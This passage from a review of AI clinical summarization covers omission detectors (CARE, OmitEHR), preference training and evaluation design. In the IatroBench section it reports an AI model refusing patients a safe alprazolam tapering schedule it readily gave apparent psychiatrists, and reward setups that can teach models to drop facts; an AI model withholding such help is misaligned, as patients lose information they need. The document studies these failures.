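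Comparing embeddings takes little computing power, but it doesn't account for clinical importance. A passage about what the patient had for lunch could stand out as clearly as one about a blood clot. Embeddings can also place opposite statements close together, such as "restart apixaban" and "do not restart apixaban", because they are about the same thing.

### CARE

CARE, a system from Bedi and colleagues, asks GPT-5-mini five times how important each source sentence is and five times how well the summary covers it. It averages the answers to get two scores from 0 to 1, one for importance and one for how likely the content is to be missing. If both scores reach their thresholds, CARE highlights the source sentence for a clinician to review but does not change the summary.

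Using both scores leaves the clinician less to review, because an importance threshold alone also flags important sentences that the summary already covers. On ACI-Bench, using importance alone raised the share of the source sent for review from 29.3% to 57.3%.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers need documents whose omissions they already know. GPT-5 labels these, using a summary written by a person as a guide to what is important. For each document, the omission loss is the share of its true omissions that CARE fails to highlight:

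**omission loss = true omissions not highlighted ÷ all true omissions**

If a summary has eight true omissions and CARE highlights seven of the missing sentences, the loss is 1/8, or 12.5%. A document with no omissions has a loss of zero. CARE tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with those that highlight the most text, and stops when it can no longer show that the average loss is below a limit. From the pairs that passed, it picks the one that gives clinicians the least to read.

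CARE guarantees with 95% confidence that the average omission loss will be no more than 15%, the limit the researchers mainly used. This guarantee holds only if the importance and coverage thresholds are set together. When the researchers set the importance threshold before adding the coverage threshold, the average loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset.

The guarantee applies to an average over many documents, so it doesn't protect any particular patient. In long documents, CARE usually finds most of the omissions but still misses at least one, as it did in 63% of hospital courses and 94% of discharge summaries from a private dataset. The loss also counts every omission equally, so missing the plan to restart apixaban adds no more to it than missing a minor symptom. The method could use severity weights, but the researchers had none that clinicians had validated.

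The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. When two clinicians labeled 15 ACI-Bench documents, the average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The summaries that guided GPT-5 can also be incomplete, and those for ACI-Bench come from the collection in which Fox and colleagues found material errors in every note they audited. The guarantee applies only to documents like the ones used to set the thresholds, so a hospital with different patients or documents would need to calibrate CARE again.

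CARE's biggest practical problem is that it marks too much of a long record for review. It highlighted 62% of the source sentences for hospital courses, 66% for the private discharge summaries and 72% for summaries of research articles. The discharge records averaged 359 sentences, so a clinician would have to review about 236 of them.

Better scoring could reduce this, and so could a narrower definition of an omission. GPT-5 labeled 61% of the sentences in the discharge records as important and missing from the summary, or about 219 sentences per patient. The summaries were only about 36 sentences long. No discharge summary of ordinary length could include all the flagged sentences, so most of them can't be facts that a safe handoff must contain.

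### Does CARE help clinicians?

To test CARE, three clinicians did 75 reviews of summaries of appointments and hospital stays, 38 without CARE and 37 with its highlights. Coverage of the true omissions was 50.4% without CARE and 79.0% with it, and the reviews took no longer.

However, the 79.0% counts an omission as found if CARE highlighted it, even if the clinician ignored the highlight. The share of omissions that clinicians marked themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They marked about half of the sentences that CARE had highlighted. They may have noticed others and seen no need to mark them again, so the share they actually noticed could lie between 60.3% and 79.0%.

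Clinicians had good reason to skip some of the highlights. Each review had about 25, and only 17.7% were true omissions according to GPT-5's labels. The clinicians' own marks were no more accurate, at 15.2%, which may reflect errors in the labels as much as errors by the clinicians.

The study doesn't show that CARE made the finished summaries safer. According to a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries, clinicians reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without CARE. All three clinicians were co-authors. Without CARE, one of them found only 20% of omissions, compared with 63% and 70% for the other two, so that one person accounts for much of the improvement in coverage.

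### OmitEHR

CARE costs 87 cents per document on the longest records, mostly because it has to ask a model how important each sentence in the record is. Lin and colleagues' OmitEHR learns in advance what is important from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used.

The researchers used 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical center, whose notes contained 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labeled whether the clinician's hospital course stated each sentence's content, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A much smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a clinician would use. For a new patient, this model picks the 100 sentences it ranks highest, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them. OmitEHR reports the ones that are missing. Checking a summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents.

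Two clinicians reviewed AI-written hospital courses for 25 admissions to check whether the reported omissions were real. For each admission, they saw the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions from OmitEHR and ten from a version that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance. They did not know which system had produced each candidate.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 56.4% | 33.2% |
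| Candidates confirmed by both | 28.4% | 6.8% |
| Average per summary confirmed by at least one | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Average per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Admissions with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR's advantage is large, and it is greatest for the omissions that both clinicians confirmed. The number of real omissions is less certain. The clinicians saw no decoys, such as sentences that the summary already covered, so nobody knows how often they would have wrongly confirmed one. They may have been influenced by an AI-written explanation of each candidate omission's context. Counting sentences can also overstate the number of missing facts if two sentences describe the same event.

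The review also doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians judged only what it reported. Checking every record in full would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission. The limit of 100 sentences is bound to exclude relevant ones. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had labeled as belonging in the summary. A typical record had more than 200 such sentences, though many of them were probably background or repetition.

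### Does OmitEHR inherit clinicians' own omissions?

A system that learns from clinicians' summaries can learn to leave out the same kinds of facts they do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may not contain everything important. How serious this is depends on whether clinicians omitted a fact by mistake or omit it routinely.

Occasional omissions in doctors' summaries should do little harm to a model trained on them. Suppose 95 out of 100 doctors mention a plan to restart a blood thinner and five forget. The model would still learn to rank such plans highly, and could then flag an AI summary that omits one.

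Omissions that doctors make habitually are more dangerous. In the review of discharge communication up to 2006, most summaries left out pending test results. If doctors at the hospital that supplied the training data do the same, the model will learn that pending results seldom belong in a summary and will rank them low. An AI summary that left out a pending biopsy could then pass without a warning.

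The model could also learn to rank allergies and medications low, because it trained only on the hospital course and doctors often record them in other parts of a discharge summary. That ranking may be reasonable for a hospital course, but ranking an allergy low could be dangerous in a nurse's shift report, which would need a model trained on shift reports.

The 25-admission review couldn't reveal inherited omissions because the clinicians never saw facts that OmitEHR ranked too low. Researchers could test for these omissions by taking complete summaries, removing facts that doctors often leave out, such as pending results, and counting how many of the removed facts OmitEHR reports.

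## Does preference-based training capture the harm of omissions?

OmitEHR learns from clinicians' summaries how to check a finished draft. Developers can also use clinicians' judgements earlier, to train the model that writes the draft. In preference-based training, people or another model choose the better of two outputs, and developers tune the model to produce more like the chosen ones.

Preference-based training can reduce omissions, because people often prefer a summary that covers more. But the training reflects the harm of an omission only if the people comparing summaries notice the omission and let it affect their choice. No published study appears to have trained a model on clinicians' choices between clinical summaries and then counted the dangerous omissions. Each available study covers only part of the question.

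### How a choice becomes a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts in three steps:

1. Models write several summaries of a post. Hired raters compare two of them and choose the better one.
2. The researchers fit a reward model, which reads a post and a summary and outputs a single score. They adjust it until the chosen summaries tend to score higher than the rejected ones.
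3. The summarizer writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and the researchers adjust the summarizer to earn higher scores. This is called reinforcement learning.

The second step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices:

**P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))**

Here *r* is a summary's score, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. If two summaries have the same score, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. To fit the reward model, researchers minimize the average of this quantity over all the comparisons:

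**loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))**

In the third step, Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward if the summarizer's output becomes too different from what it produced at the start of the step. The reward model has learned to score only summaries like those the raters saw, so its scores for very different text could be misleading.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, give its formula, which can be written as:

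**loss = −log σ(β × [L(chosen) − L(rejected)])**

*L* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the summarizer is to write that summary than it was before training. It replaces the reward, and β controls how far the summarizer may move from its starting point. Minimizing the loss makes chosen summaries more likely relative to rejected ones. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less computation, but it also learns only from which summary somebody chose.

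Neither formula has a term for harm. Both also apply to whole summaries, so the training signal doesn't identify which sentence decided the choice. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) measured how the reward was distributed across the text when models were trained with DPO to write radiology reports. Little of it fell on the medical phrases that determine whether a report is correct. The preferred reports also differed from the models' own in length and structure, and the models learned those differences instead. They got better at distinguishing preferred reports from rejected ones, but their clinical accuracy stalled.

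### What the reward reflects

Suppose raters compare pairs of summaries for the 74-year-old man with pneumonia. The summaries in each pair are identical except that one omits one fact. Raters who notice the omission choose the fuller summary, and the rest choose at random. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Missing fact | Harm | Raters who notice | Raters who choose the fuller summary | Difference in reward |
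|---|---|---|---|---|
| He prefers a low-salt diet | Mild | 90% | 95% | 2.94 |
| Restart apixaban on Thursday evening | Severe | 30% | 65% | 0.62 |

The last column shows the score advantage that would produce those choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. For the diet, this is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94. The reward for mentioning the diet is nearly five times the reward for mentioning the apixaban, because more raters noticed the diet.

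The reward can even favor the omission. If only 10% of raters notice the missing apixaban and choose the fuller summary, and 60% of the others choose the shorter one because it reads better, raters choose the fuller summary 46% of the time overall. Its reward is then 0.16 lower, so training would teach the model to leave the plan out. At the same 60% preference, at least 17% of raters would have to notice the omission before training discouraged it.

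Comparisons can show which omission is worse if they force a trade-off. When one summary includes only the diet and the other only the apixaban, a clinician who notices both differences will choose the second. With enough choices like this, a reward model could learn that apixaban matters more. But ordinary pairs of drafts differ in many ways, including wording and length, so few isolate this kind of trade-off.

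### Facts that both summaries leave out

A rater comparing two summaries side by side can spot some omissions more easily than a clinician who has only one draft to review. If only one summary mentions apixaban, the rater sees the drug's name and can ask why it is missing from the other.

The rater still needs the record to find out whether a fact that appears in only one summary is true. If one summary falsely says "a repeat chest X-ray on Wednesday showed that the lung had cleared", the other may seem to have omitted a useful result, and a rater who doesn't check the record could reward the fabrication.

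If both summaries omit the plan to restart apixaban, comparing them provides no information about that omission, however dangerous it is. This could happen often, because the summaries usually come from the same model or similar ones. Suppose a model mentions the plan in 10% of its summaries. Two independent summaries would both omit it 81% of the time and both include it 1% of the time. Only the remaining 18% of pairs would give a rater the chance to prefer the summary that includes it.

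Generalization can partly make up for this. If raters often reward summaries that include plans to restart insulin or blood pressure drugs, the model may start to mention apixaban too. But the model has much less to learn from if no draft includes that kind of fact.

### Equal preference, twice the omissions

The most relevant evidence about clinicians' preferences comes from *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of the discharge summaries for 100 San Francisco hospital stays from 2019 to 2022. Twenty-two physicians compared these narratives in 2024 with the ones the patients' own doctors had written, without knowing which was which.

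| | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Fabrications per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Errors that could cause permanent harm or worse | 6 | 5 |
| Overall potential for harm (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
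| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |

The reviewers showed no significant preference for either version. Yet the AI narratives had twice as many omissions as the physicians' narratives and more than twice the overall harm score. The difference in fabrications could have been due to chance. Omissions made up five of the six most harmful AI errors and all five of the most harmful physician errors.

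The reviewers noticed that the AI narratives were less comprehensive, but they probably weighed this against the AI's more concise and coherent writing. They also worked under better conditions than most preference-based training provides, because they were hospital physicians who had searched each narrative for errors, using the patient's notes, before rating it. Raters who only skim two drafts would presumably give omissions even less weight.

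The physicians may still have considered harm even though they preferred the two sets of narratives equally often. The sets had nearly the same number of very harmful errors, and both had average harm scores below 1, the level of brief distress or inconvenience. A physician could reasonably accept slightly more risk in exchange for a clearer document. The averages also don't show how physicians chose within each pair. They may have consistently rejected whichever narrative had the more dangerous omission, and a reward model could learn from those choices even if physicians chose each set equally often overall.

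The researchers trained no model, so their results show only what data a developer could train on. If a reward model trained on these choices considered only whether a narrative resembled the AI's or the physicians', it would give both styles the same score. The developer would also need the harm ratings to teach the model that the AI style carried more risk.

Raters might choose differently if asked "Which would you rather act on without opening the chart?" instead of "Which is better?" In the Dutch study by Mehri and colleagues, clinicians were less willing to trust AI summaries than physician summaries, even though the two had equal total scores.

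### Earlier evidence from general text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had already found, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, that preferences can give too little weight to serious errors. They asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to mark whether each text had any of ten types of error. They then estimated how much each type lowered the quality rating.

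Refusing to answer lowered perceived quality the most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source had much smaller effects. Crowdworkers also missed more of these errors when the writing was assertive, and assertiveness correlated strongly with perceived quality (0.68).

The study's ten types did not include omission, so it can't show whether raters underweight missing facts more than false ones. Its findings on assertiveness may still apply to clinical summaries. A hurried rater might prefer "Plan: continue usual treatment" to "apixaban paused, restart date to be confirmed" because the first sounds more decisive.

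Training on human preferences can also make summaries less faithful to the source. Choi and colleagues compared models trained only on example summaries of Reddit posts with versions also trained on human preferences. AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports a summary, fell from 89.2 to 83.1 after reinforcement learning and to 88.1 after DPO, and another automatic measure also fell. Neither measure can detect omissions, so coverage may still have improved.

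### When preferences favor coverage

Stiennon and colleagues' results suggest that preference-based training improved coverage. Their models beat models trained only on examples on every quality raters scored, and the advantage was largest for coverage of the post's important information. Across models, coverage also correlated strongly with overall quality.

The raters' other choices fit this pattern. They preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the summaries that came with them. The researchers examined the 20 articles where this preference was strongest and found that 13 of the summaries omitted a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. Raters seem to have penalized both kinds of error.

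The conditions made omissions unusually easy to notice. Reddit posts are short enough to read in full, and the summaries were at most 48 tokens long. The researchers trained the raters closely and asked them how well each summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post, much as a family doctor relies on a discharge summary. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time. A clinician comparing two hospital-course summaries would have to read hundreds of sentences to judge coverage equally well.

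Even for short posts, raters disagreed about how to weigh the two kinds of error. In one comparison that the researchers selected because it was hard, one summary falsely said that a bride was unsure whether to try on wedding dresses, while the other was accurate but missed the gist of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the incomplete one.

Some of the improvement came from length. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that raters tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. After adjusting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that people still preferred their larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, a drop of roughly 5 percentage points. Length also explained about a third of that model's advantage over one trained only on examples.

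Length can matter much more in other tasks. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the gains from human feedback in three settings. They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which had learned a preference for length from the data. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people may have good reason to favor longer answers, because these often contain more detail.

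A reward for length would probably reduce the number of omissions, but it wouldn't favor the facts that are most dangerous to omit. The summarizer could earn the reward by adding the man's diet, his normal blood results and a second account of the drainage. It's also unclear whether training on clinicians' preferences would make summaries longer or shorter. The San Francisco physicians rated the AI narratives as more concise and liked them just as much, so a model trained on similar choices might not write longer ones.

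### Lopsided incentives in medical advice

Most of this research concerns raters who fail to notice omissions or give them little weight. A developer could also design a reward that gives omissions too little weight. In *IatroBench*, David Gringras, a physician at Harvard, proposes that if training penalizes harmful statements heavily and omissions barely at all, a model's safest strategy is to withhold information. He compares this to defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests because the legal system punishes them for missing a diagnosis but not for overtesting.

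One of the 60 scenarios concerns a person who has ten days of alprazolam (Xanax) left, can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a tapering schedule, though it explained the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. It gave a schedule every time the question appeared to come from a psychiatrist, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the refusals.

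Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored all the answers for omission harm using a simple rubric, and Claude Opus also graded some of them against a list of critical actions. Of the 551 answers in which Opus found some omission harm, Gemini scored 477 (87%) as having none. Gemini's rubric capped the omission score at 1 out of 4 for any answer that offered "at least one concrete, actionable path forward", so a referral to an emergency department was enough to keep the score low.

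Two physicians who used the same rubric on 100 answers agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Using clinicians as graders therefore wouldn't solve the problem if the rubric excuses the omission. A reward based on such a rubric would do little to discourage a model from withholding information.

Some of the 477 answers may not be dangerous omissions. Gringras's reference answer for the alprazolam case says that ten days is too short for a safe full taper, and no independent panel has determined the best advice. Some of the zeros may be fair. Opus's own grades show it withholding much more from patients than from doctors (a gap of 0.65), but Gemini's grades show a gap of only 0.06.

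The results also don't show that training caused the omissions. Gringras had no access to the companies' training data or rewards. He predicted that models with more safety training would show a larger gap between their answers to patients and to doctors, but found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of 0.10). That test included only five models, so it could have missed even a strong relationship.

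He also chose scenarios in which caution conflicts with what the patient needs, and kept only those that had triggered caution in at least four models during pilot tests. The rates therefore don't apply to ordinary medical questions. GPT-5.2's average omission score of 1.13 included 18 blank answers that received the maximum score of 4. Without those answers, the average was 0.64.

Summarizing a record also creates less of this conflict. There is no obvious reason why a model that avoids giving a patient a drug schedule would also avoid telling a doctor that the ward team paused apixaban. The risk for handoffs is that developers may carefully penalize fabrications, which they can check sentence by sentence, but seldom penalize omissions.

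### Training against fabrications alone

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, trained models in roughly this way. A model wrote discharge instructions from a patient's hospital course. Software flagged unsupported statements, and the model revised them. The researchers then used DPO with the revision as the preferred version and the first draft as the rejected one, so no clinician had to choose between them.

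Clinicians found 29 hallucinations in the original output of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and 15 after preference-based training. Unsupported statements fell from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8. Training the original model to imitate clinicians' own instructions raised the total from 29 to 57.

The main results include no count of omissions. This is a serious gap, because deleting a sentence is an easy way to fix an unsupported statement. If "restart apixaban on Friday" has the wrong day, a revision could correct the day or remove the plan. Either would eliminate the false statement, but if the plan is removed, the preferred version in the training pair might omit the drug. Seethakantha and colleagues note that earlier methods of repeated revision could remove important content.

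Some signs are reassuring. Clinicians' average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90, which would be surprising if the model had simply written less. The best version used MedCAT, a detector that compares medical concepts in the source and the summary and can also flag missing ones. But relevance ratings, like other quality scores, can miss a single dangerous omission.

Replacing the hallucination detector with a general LLM judge wouldn't necessarily help. Fox and colleagues found that ordinary LLM judges are much worse at detecting omissions than false statements, so preferences from such a judge would have the same weakness.

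### Rewards for covering facts

Another approach is to list the facts in the source and reward the summarizer for including them. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, did this for notes of medical appointments. GPT-4o extracted a list of claims from each conversation. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote three notes, and GPT-4o checked two things about each:

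- recall, the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes;
- precision, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports.

The reward combines them into an F1 score and multiplies it by 10:

**reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Training raises the probability of notes that score above their group's average and lowers the probability of the others. Recall rose from 0.646 to 0.692 and precision from 0.844 to 0.899. Both also rose on ACI-Bench, a set of simulated appointments that the researchers hadn't used for training. A model can therefore learn to leave out less without inventing more.

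The trained model still left out 31% of the claims, and the scores don't show how many of those mattered. The evaluation used the same measure as the training reward, so some of the improvement could reflect what GPT-4o accepts as a match. A separate evaluation using GPT-5 also showed fewer omissions and hallucinations after training. The researchers worked at Oracle, which sells record systems with AI summaries.

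This reward counts every claim equally. Suppose the record of the man with pneumonia contains 40 claims, and two summaries of it have no false statements. A summary that leaves out only the plan to restart apixaban scores 9.87, while one that includes the plan but leaves out ten minor background facts scores 8.57. Training would favor the first summary, even though its omission is more dangerous.

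*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a similar reward based on matching medical concepts. Depending on how it handles instructions, such a reward might score "apixaban paused" and "restart apixaban" about the same because both mention the drug.

Physicians can write rubrics that weight facts by importance. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites research by Ismail and colleagues in which models did well on low-stakes items, such as communication, but often omitted warnings and the need for emergency care. The review concludes that a critical omission should cap the total score, much like a veto for must-carry facts. A training reward could apply the same cap.

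Jhaveri and colleagues set the reward to zero if the F1 score fell below 0.6. This cutoff shortened training from three rounds to two, with about the same final result. A developer could instead set the reward to zero when any must-carry fact is missing. In the example above, the summary without apixaban would then get a reward of zero, and the other would still get 8.57.

Under a strict cutoff, the model would learn nothing from a patient if all three drafts omitted the apixaban plan, because each would score zero and none would be above the group's average. If each draft had a 10% chance of including the plan, all three would omit it 73% of the time. A low cap would have the same effect if all three drafts reached it. Deducting a fixed number of points would let the model learn from other differences between the drafts, but none of the drafts would show it how to include the missing fact.

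Developers can avoid this problem by making the pairs themselves. They take a summary that contains every required fact, remove one fact from a copy, and train the model to prefer the original. The two versions differ only in that fact, so neither style nor a rater's inattention can obscure it. Fox and colleagues made similar pairs to test judges. The main difficulty is deciding which facts a summary must include, and a model trained on these pairs could still miss a type of fact that nobody thought to remove.

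### What a missing entry means to a reward

A radiology study shows why a reward needs an explicit rule for missing information. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A second model used the checklist to decide whether a sentence from a report was correct, and the first model earned a reward if the decision was right. During training, software marked as absent every finding the checklist didn't mention.

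A model could therefore skip findings that were absent without losing any reward. Before training, the model listed an average of 10.4 findings. Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced averages of 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. The reward didn't consistently cause omissions, so a developer who looked at only one run could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Models also differed in how they treated a missing entry. When a checklist didn't mention a finding that the X-ray's label marked as absent, one model accepted a sentence such as "no pleural effusion" 1% of the time and another 97%. A reward from a model like the second could train a summarizer to treat a blank allergy entry as equivalent to "no known drug allergies", the line missing from Nini Loomis's shift report.

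Radiologists' reports often omit findings that are visible on the X-ray, so ordinary training can teach a model that those findings are absent. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) instead treats unmentioned findings as unknown and creates preference pairs by editing reports. This consistently improved detection of several conditions. However, the method relies on an estimate of how common each finding really is, which would be hard to obtain for something as varied as the facts in a hospital record.

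### Learning from clinicians' edits

Hospitals already collect another form of feedback whenever a clinician corrects an AI draft. Developers can train a model to imitate the edited version or to prefer it over the original draft. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of imitating edited versions in *Actionable Feedback*.

They first examined edits to notes from 30,000 appointments between 2023 and 2026. They estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained added information that the model's input didn't support. The clinician might have seen a new laboratory result or spoken to a colleague. The added information may be true and important, but a model trained on these edits can't learn to retrieve facts it never received, and it may instead learn to invent ones that sound similar.

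The researchers couldn't publish those notes, so they made a test set from 5,821 hospital stays in a public database. Small models drafted the hospital course, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the version the patient's clinician had written. Of its edits to clinical content, 23% to 32% restored omitted information.

Training on all the edits made the summaries cover more of what clinicians had included but also increased unsupported statements. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, the overlap in medical concepts with clinicians' summaries rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while an automatic version of the PDSQI-9 accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and judged the original model's version better supported by the notes in eight cases.

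Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to remove edits that the patient's notes didn't support. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the improvement in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. In nine of the ten cases, the nurse practitioners judged the resulting summaries at least as well supported as the original model's. The filter made mistakes. For one model, it agreed with clinicians on about 78% of the edits they checked. Several of the researchers worked for Abridge, which sells an AI scribe.

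The simulated editor, GPT-5.5, was probably more thorough than a busy clinician because it had a complete hospital course to copy missing facts from. Clinicians reviewing AI drafts have usually caught only a quarter to a half of the errors. Suppose 100 drafts leave out a plan to restart a blood thinner and clinicians restore it in 33. A model trained to imitate the edited versions would have 67 approved examples without the plan and would learn to treat the omission as normal.

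Preference pairs could handle omissions better. In the 33 corrected cases, the edited version contains the plan and the draft doesn't, so training favors including it. In the other 67, both versions lack it, so they provide no direct evidence. Neither method would learn about a fact that no editor ever restored. Jeong and colleagues didn't train on pairs, so whether DPO would have this advantage in practice is unknown.

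### The closest direct test

Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, with DPO to rewrite informal nursing notes in a clear, professional format. They used 8,838 notes that intensive care nurses wrote about patients with heart failure from 2001 to 2012. After training, experts' ratings rose by 14.5 points for completeness and 14.4 points for accuracy.

This is encouraging, but the researchers based the preferences on each text's source rather than having clinicians compare two notes. A version written by a GPT model and verified by an expert always ranked above Mistral's version, which always ranked above the nurse's original. A completeness rating also doesn't show how many critical facts were missing.

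This ranking could even reward an omission. The nurse's original is the source, so it is the only version that can't leave out anything in the source. If the GPT version dropped a drug allergy and the expert didn't notice, training would still favor the GPT version. The task also requires far less selection than a handoff summary, since the model rewrites one short note and doesn't have to choose what to include from a whole hospital record.

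Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same summarizer on the same pairs of drafts. For one copy, clinicians would choose the draft they preferred; for the other, they would choose after seeing a list of the facts that a safe handoff of that patient must include. If the second copy left out fewer required facts in summaries for new patients, without adding more false statements, ordinary preferences would have failed to capture some of the harm of omissions.

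## How should a clinical evaluation of handoff summaries be structured?

A hospital that trains, buys or updates a summarizer needs to know how often a dangerous omission or false statement will reach the next clinician. Published evaluations rarely measure this. In Bednarczyk's review of 32 studies, selected from 144 on PubMed, only one analyzed the risk to patients. Eight looked at usefulness, such as readability and effects on workflow, and seven looked at bias. Sixteen studied errors, but their definitions and methods varied widely.

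A sound evaluation starts with the patient's record, then turns to the summary, and ends with the clinicians who use it. The early steps put nobody at risk, so a hospital can reject a bad tool before it reaches a ward.

### Choose the facts before anyone sees a summary

Two clinicians read each test patient's record and list the facts the summary must include. At least one of them should do the receiving clinician's job, because a ward nurse and a family doctor need different facts. They agree on one list before the AI writes its summary and don't change it afterward. Otherwise, they may judge the summary only on the topics it covers, and a team hoping for a good result could drop inconvenient facts from the list.

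For the 74-year-old man with pneumonia, part of the list might look like this:

| Must-carry fact | What the summary has to include | Harm if nobody notices it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban paused on Monday, to restart on Thursday evening | The drug, the pause and the restart time | Severe |
| Heart scan ordered for possible heart failure | That the diagnosis is only suspected and the result is pending | Moderate |
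| Fluid drained from around the right lung on Wednesday | The procedure, the side and the day | Moderate |

The middle column prevents arguments later. A summary that says only "apixaban paused" would fail, because the reader wouldn't know when to restart it.

Stanford used a quicker method when it tested AI shift summaries for nurses in 2024. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team listed what an ideal note for patients with acute chest pain should contain and used the list to write the prompt. Six nurses then rated the summaries for correctness, completeness, conciseness and harm. Using one list per diagnosis saves a lot of work, but the list can't include facts specific to one patient, such as a paused blood thinner. A hospital could start with a list like Stanford's and add to it for each patient.

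The clinicians should check each summary against the whole record, not just the text the software selects. At UC San Diego, Epic's tool drew only on discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, according to Kahl and colleagues. A clinician who read only those notes would not notice that the tool had missed a pharmacist's warning. For each omission, the clinicians should also record whether the fact reached the model, which shows whether to fix the prompt or the selection of notes.

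Evaluators also need to set the time at which the record ends. If the software writes a summary at 4 a.m. and a nurse reads it at 7 a.m., a dangerous blood result from 6 a.m. belongs on the list of facts the nurse needs, even though it wasn't available when the software wrote the summary.

### Grade the harm of each fact

Two clinicians then separately grade how much harm leaving out each fact could do. The five-level severity scales from criticality analysis would work. The clinicians grade before any summary exists, so they can't know whether a person or a model will leave a fact out. This should protect the grades from omission bias and from opinions about AI.

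Reviewers must first find the false statements. Graders can then score the consequences of each one on the same scale, without knowing who wrote it.

Evaluators should report how well the two graders agreed. For a related task, Lin and colleagues had two internal medicine clinicians independently label 300 sentences from 15 admissions by whether the hospital course included their content. A third person settled disagreements. The clinicians' weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.647. GPT-5-mini's kappas with the two clinicians were lower (0.454 and 0.414), so a hospital shouldn't assume that a model can replace one of them.

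A simple percentage can make agreement look much better than it is. Suppose two graders each call 5 of 100 facts severe, but have only one of those facts in common. They agree on 92 facts, but on only one of the nine that either called severe, and their kappa is 0.16. Williams and colleagues had one physician assign all the harm scores in their San Francisco study, so we don't know how much a second physician would have disagreed.

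### Count omissions and false statements separately

Evaluators should count omissions and false statements separately, each with its own denominator. Suppose 300 summaries omit 48 of the 2,400 facts they should contain, and 45 of their 9,000 statements are false. A clinician would encounter the two errors about equally often, with 16 omissions and 15 false statements per 100 summaries, even though the omission rate is 2% of required facts and the commission rate is only 0.5% of statements. Evaluators should therefore report each error both as a percentage and per 100 summaries, along with the share of summaries that have at least one severe error.

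A study at five London hospital sites scored omissions and false statements together. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that researchers compared 645 summaries by GPT-4o mini with 649 by clinicians. Reviewers gave 26.2% of the AI summaries and 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries a score of 3 or more for potential harm from missing or incorrect data. The combined score can't show whether the AI summaries had fewer omissions, fewer false statements or both, so a hospital that adopted the tool wouldn't know which error to warn its doctors about.

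### Compare the AI with clinicians

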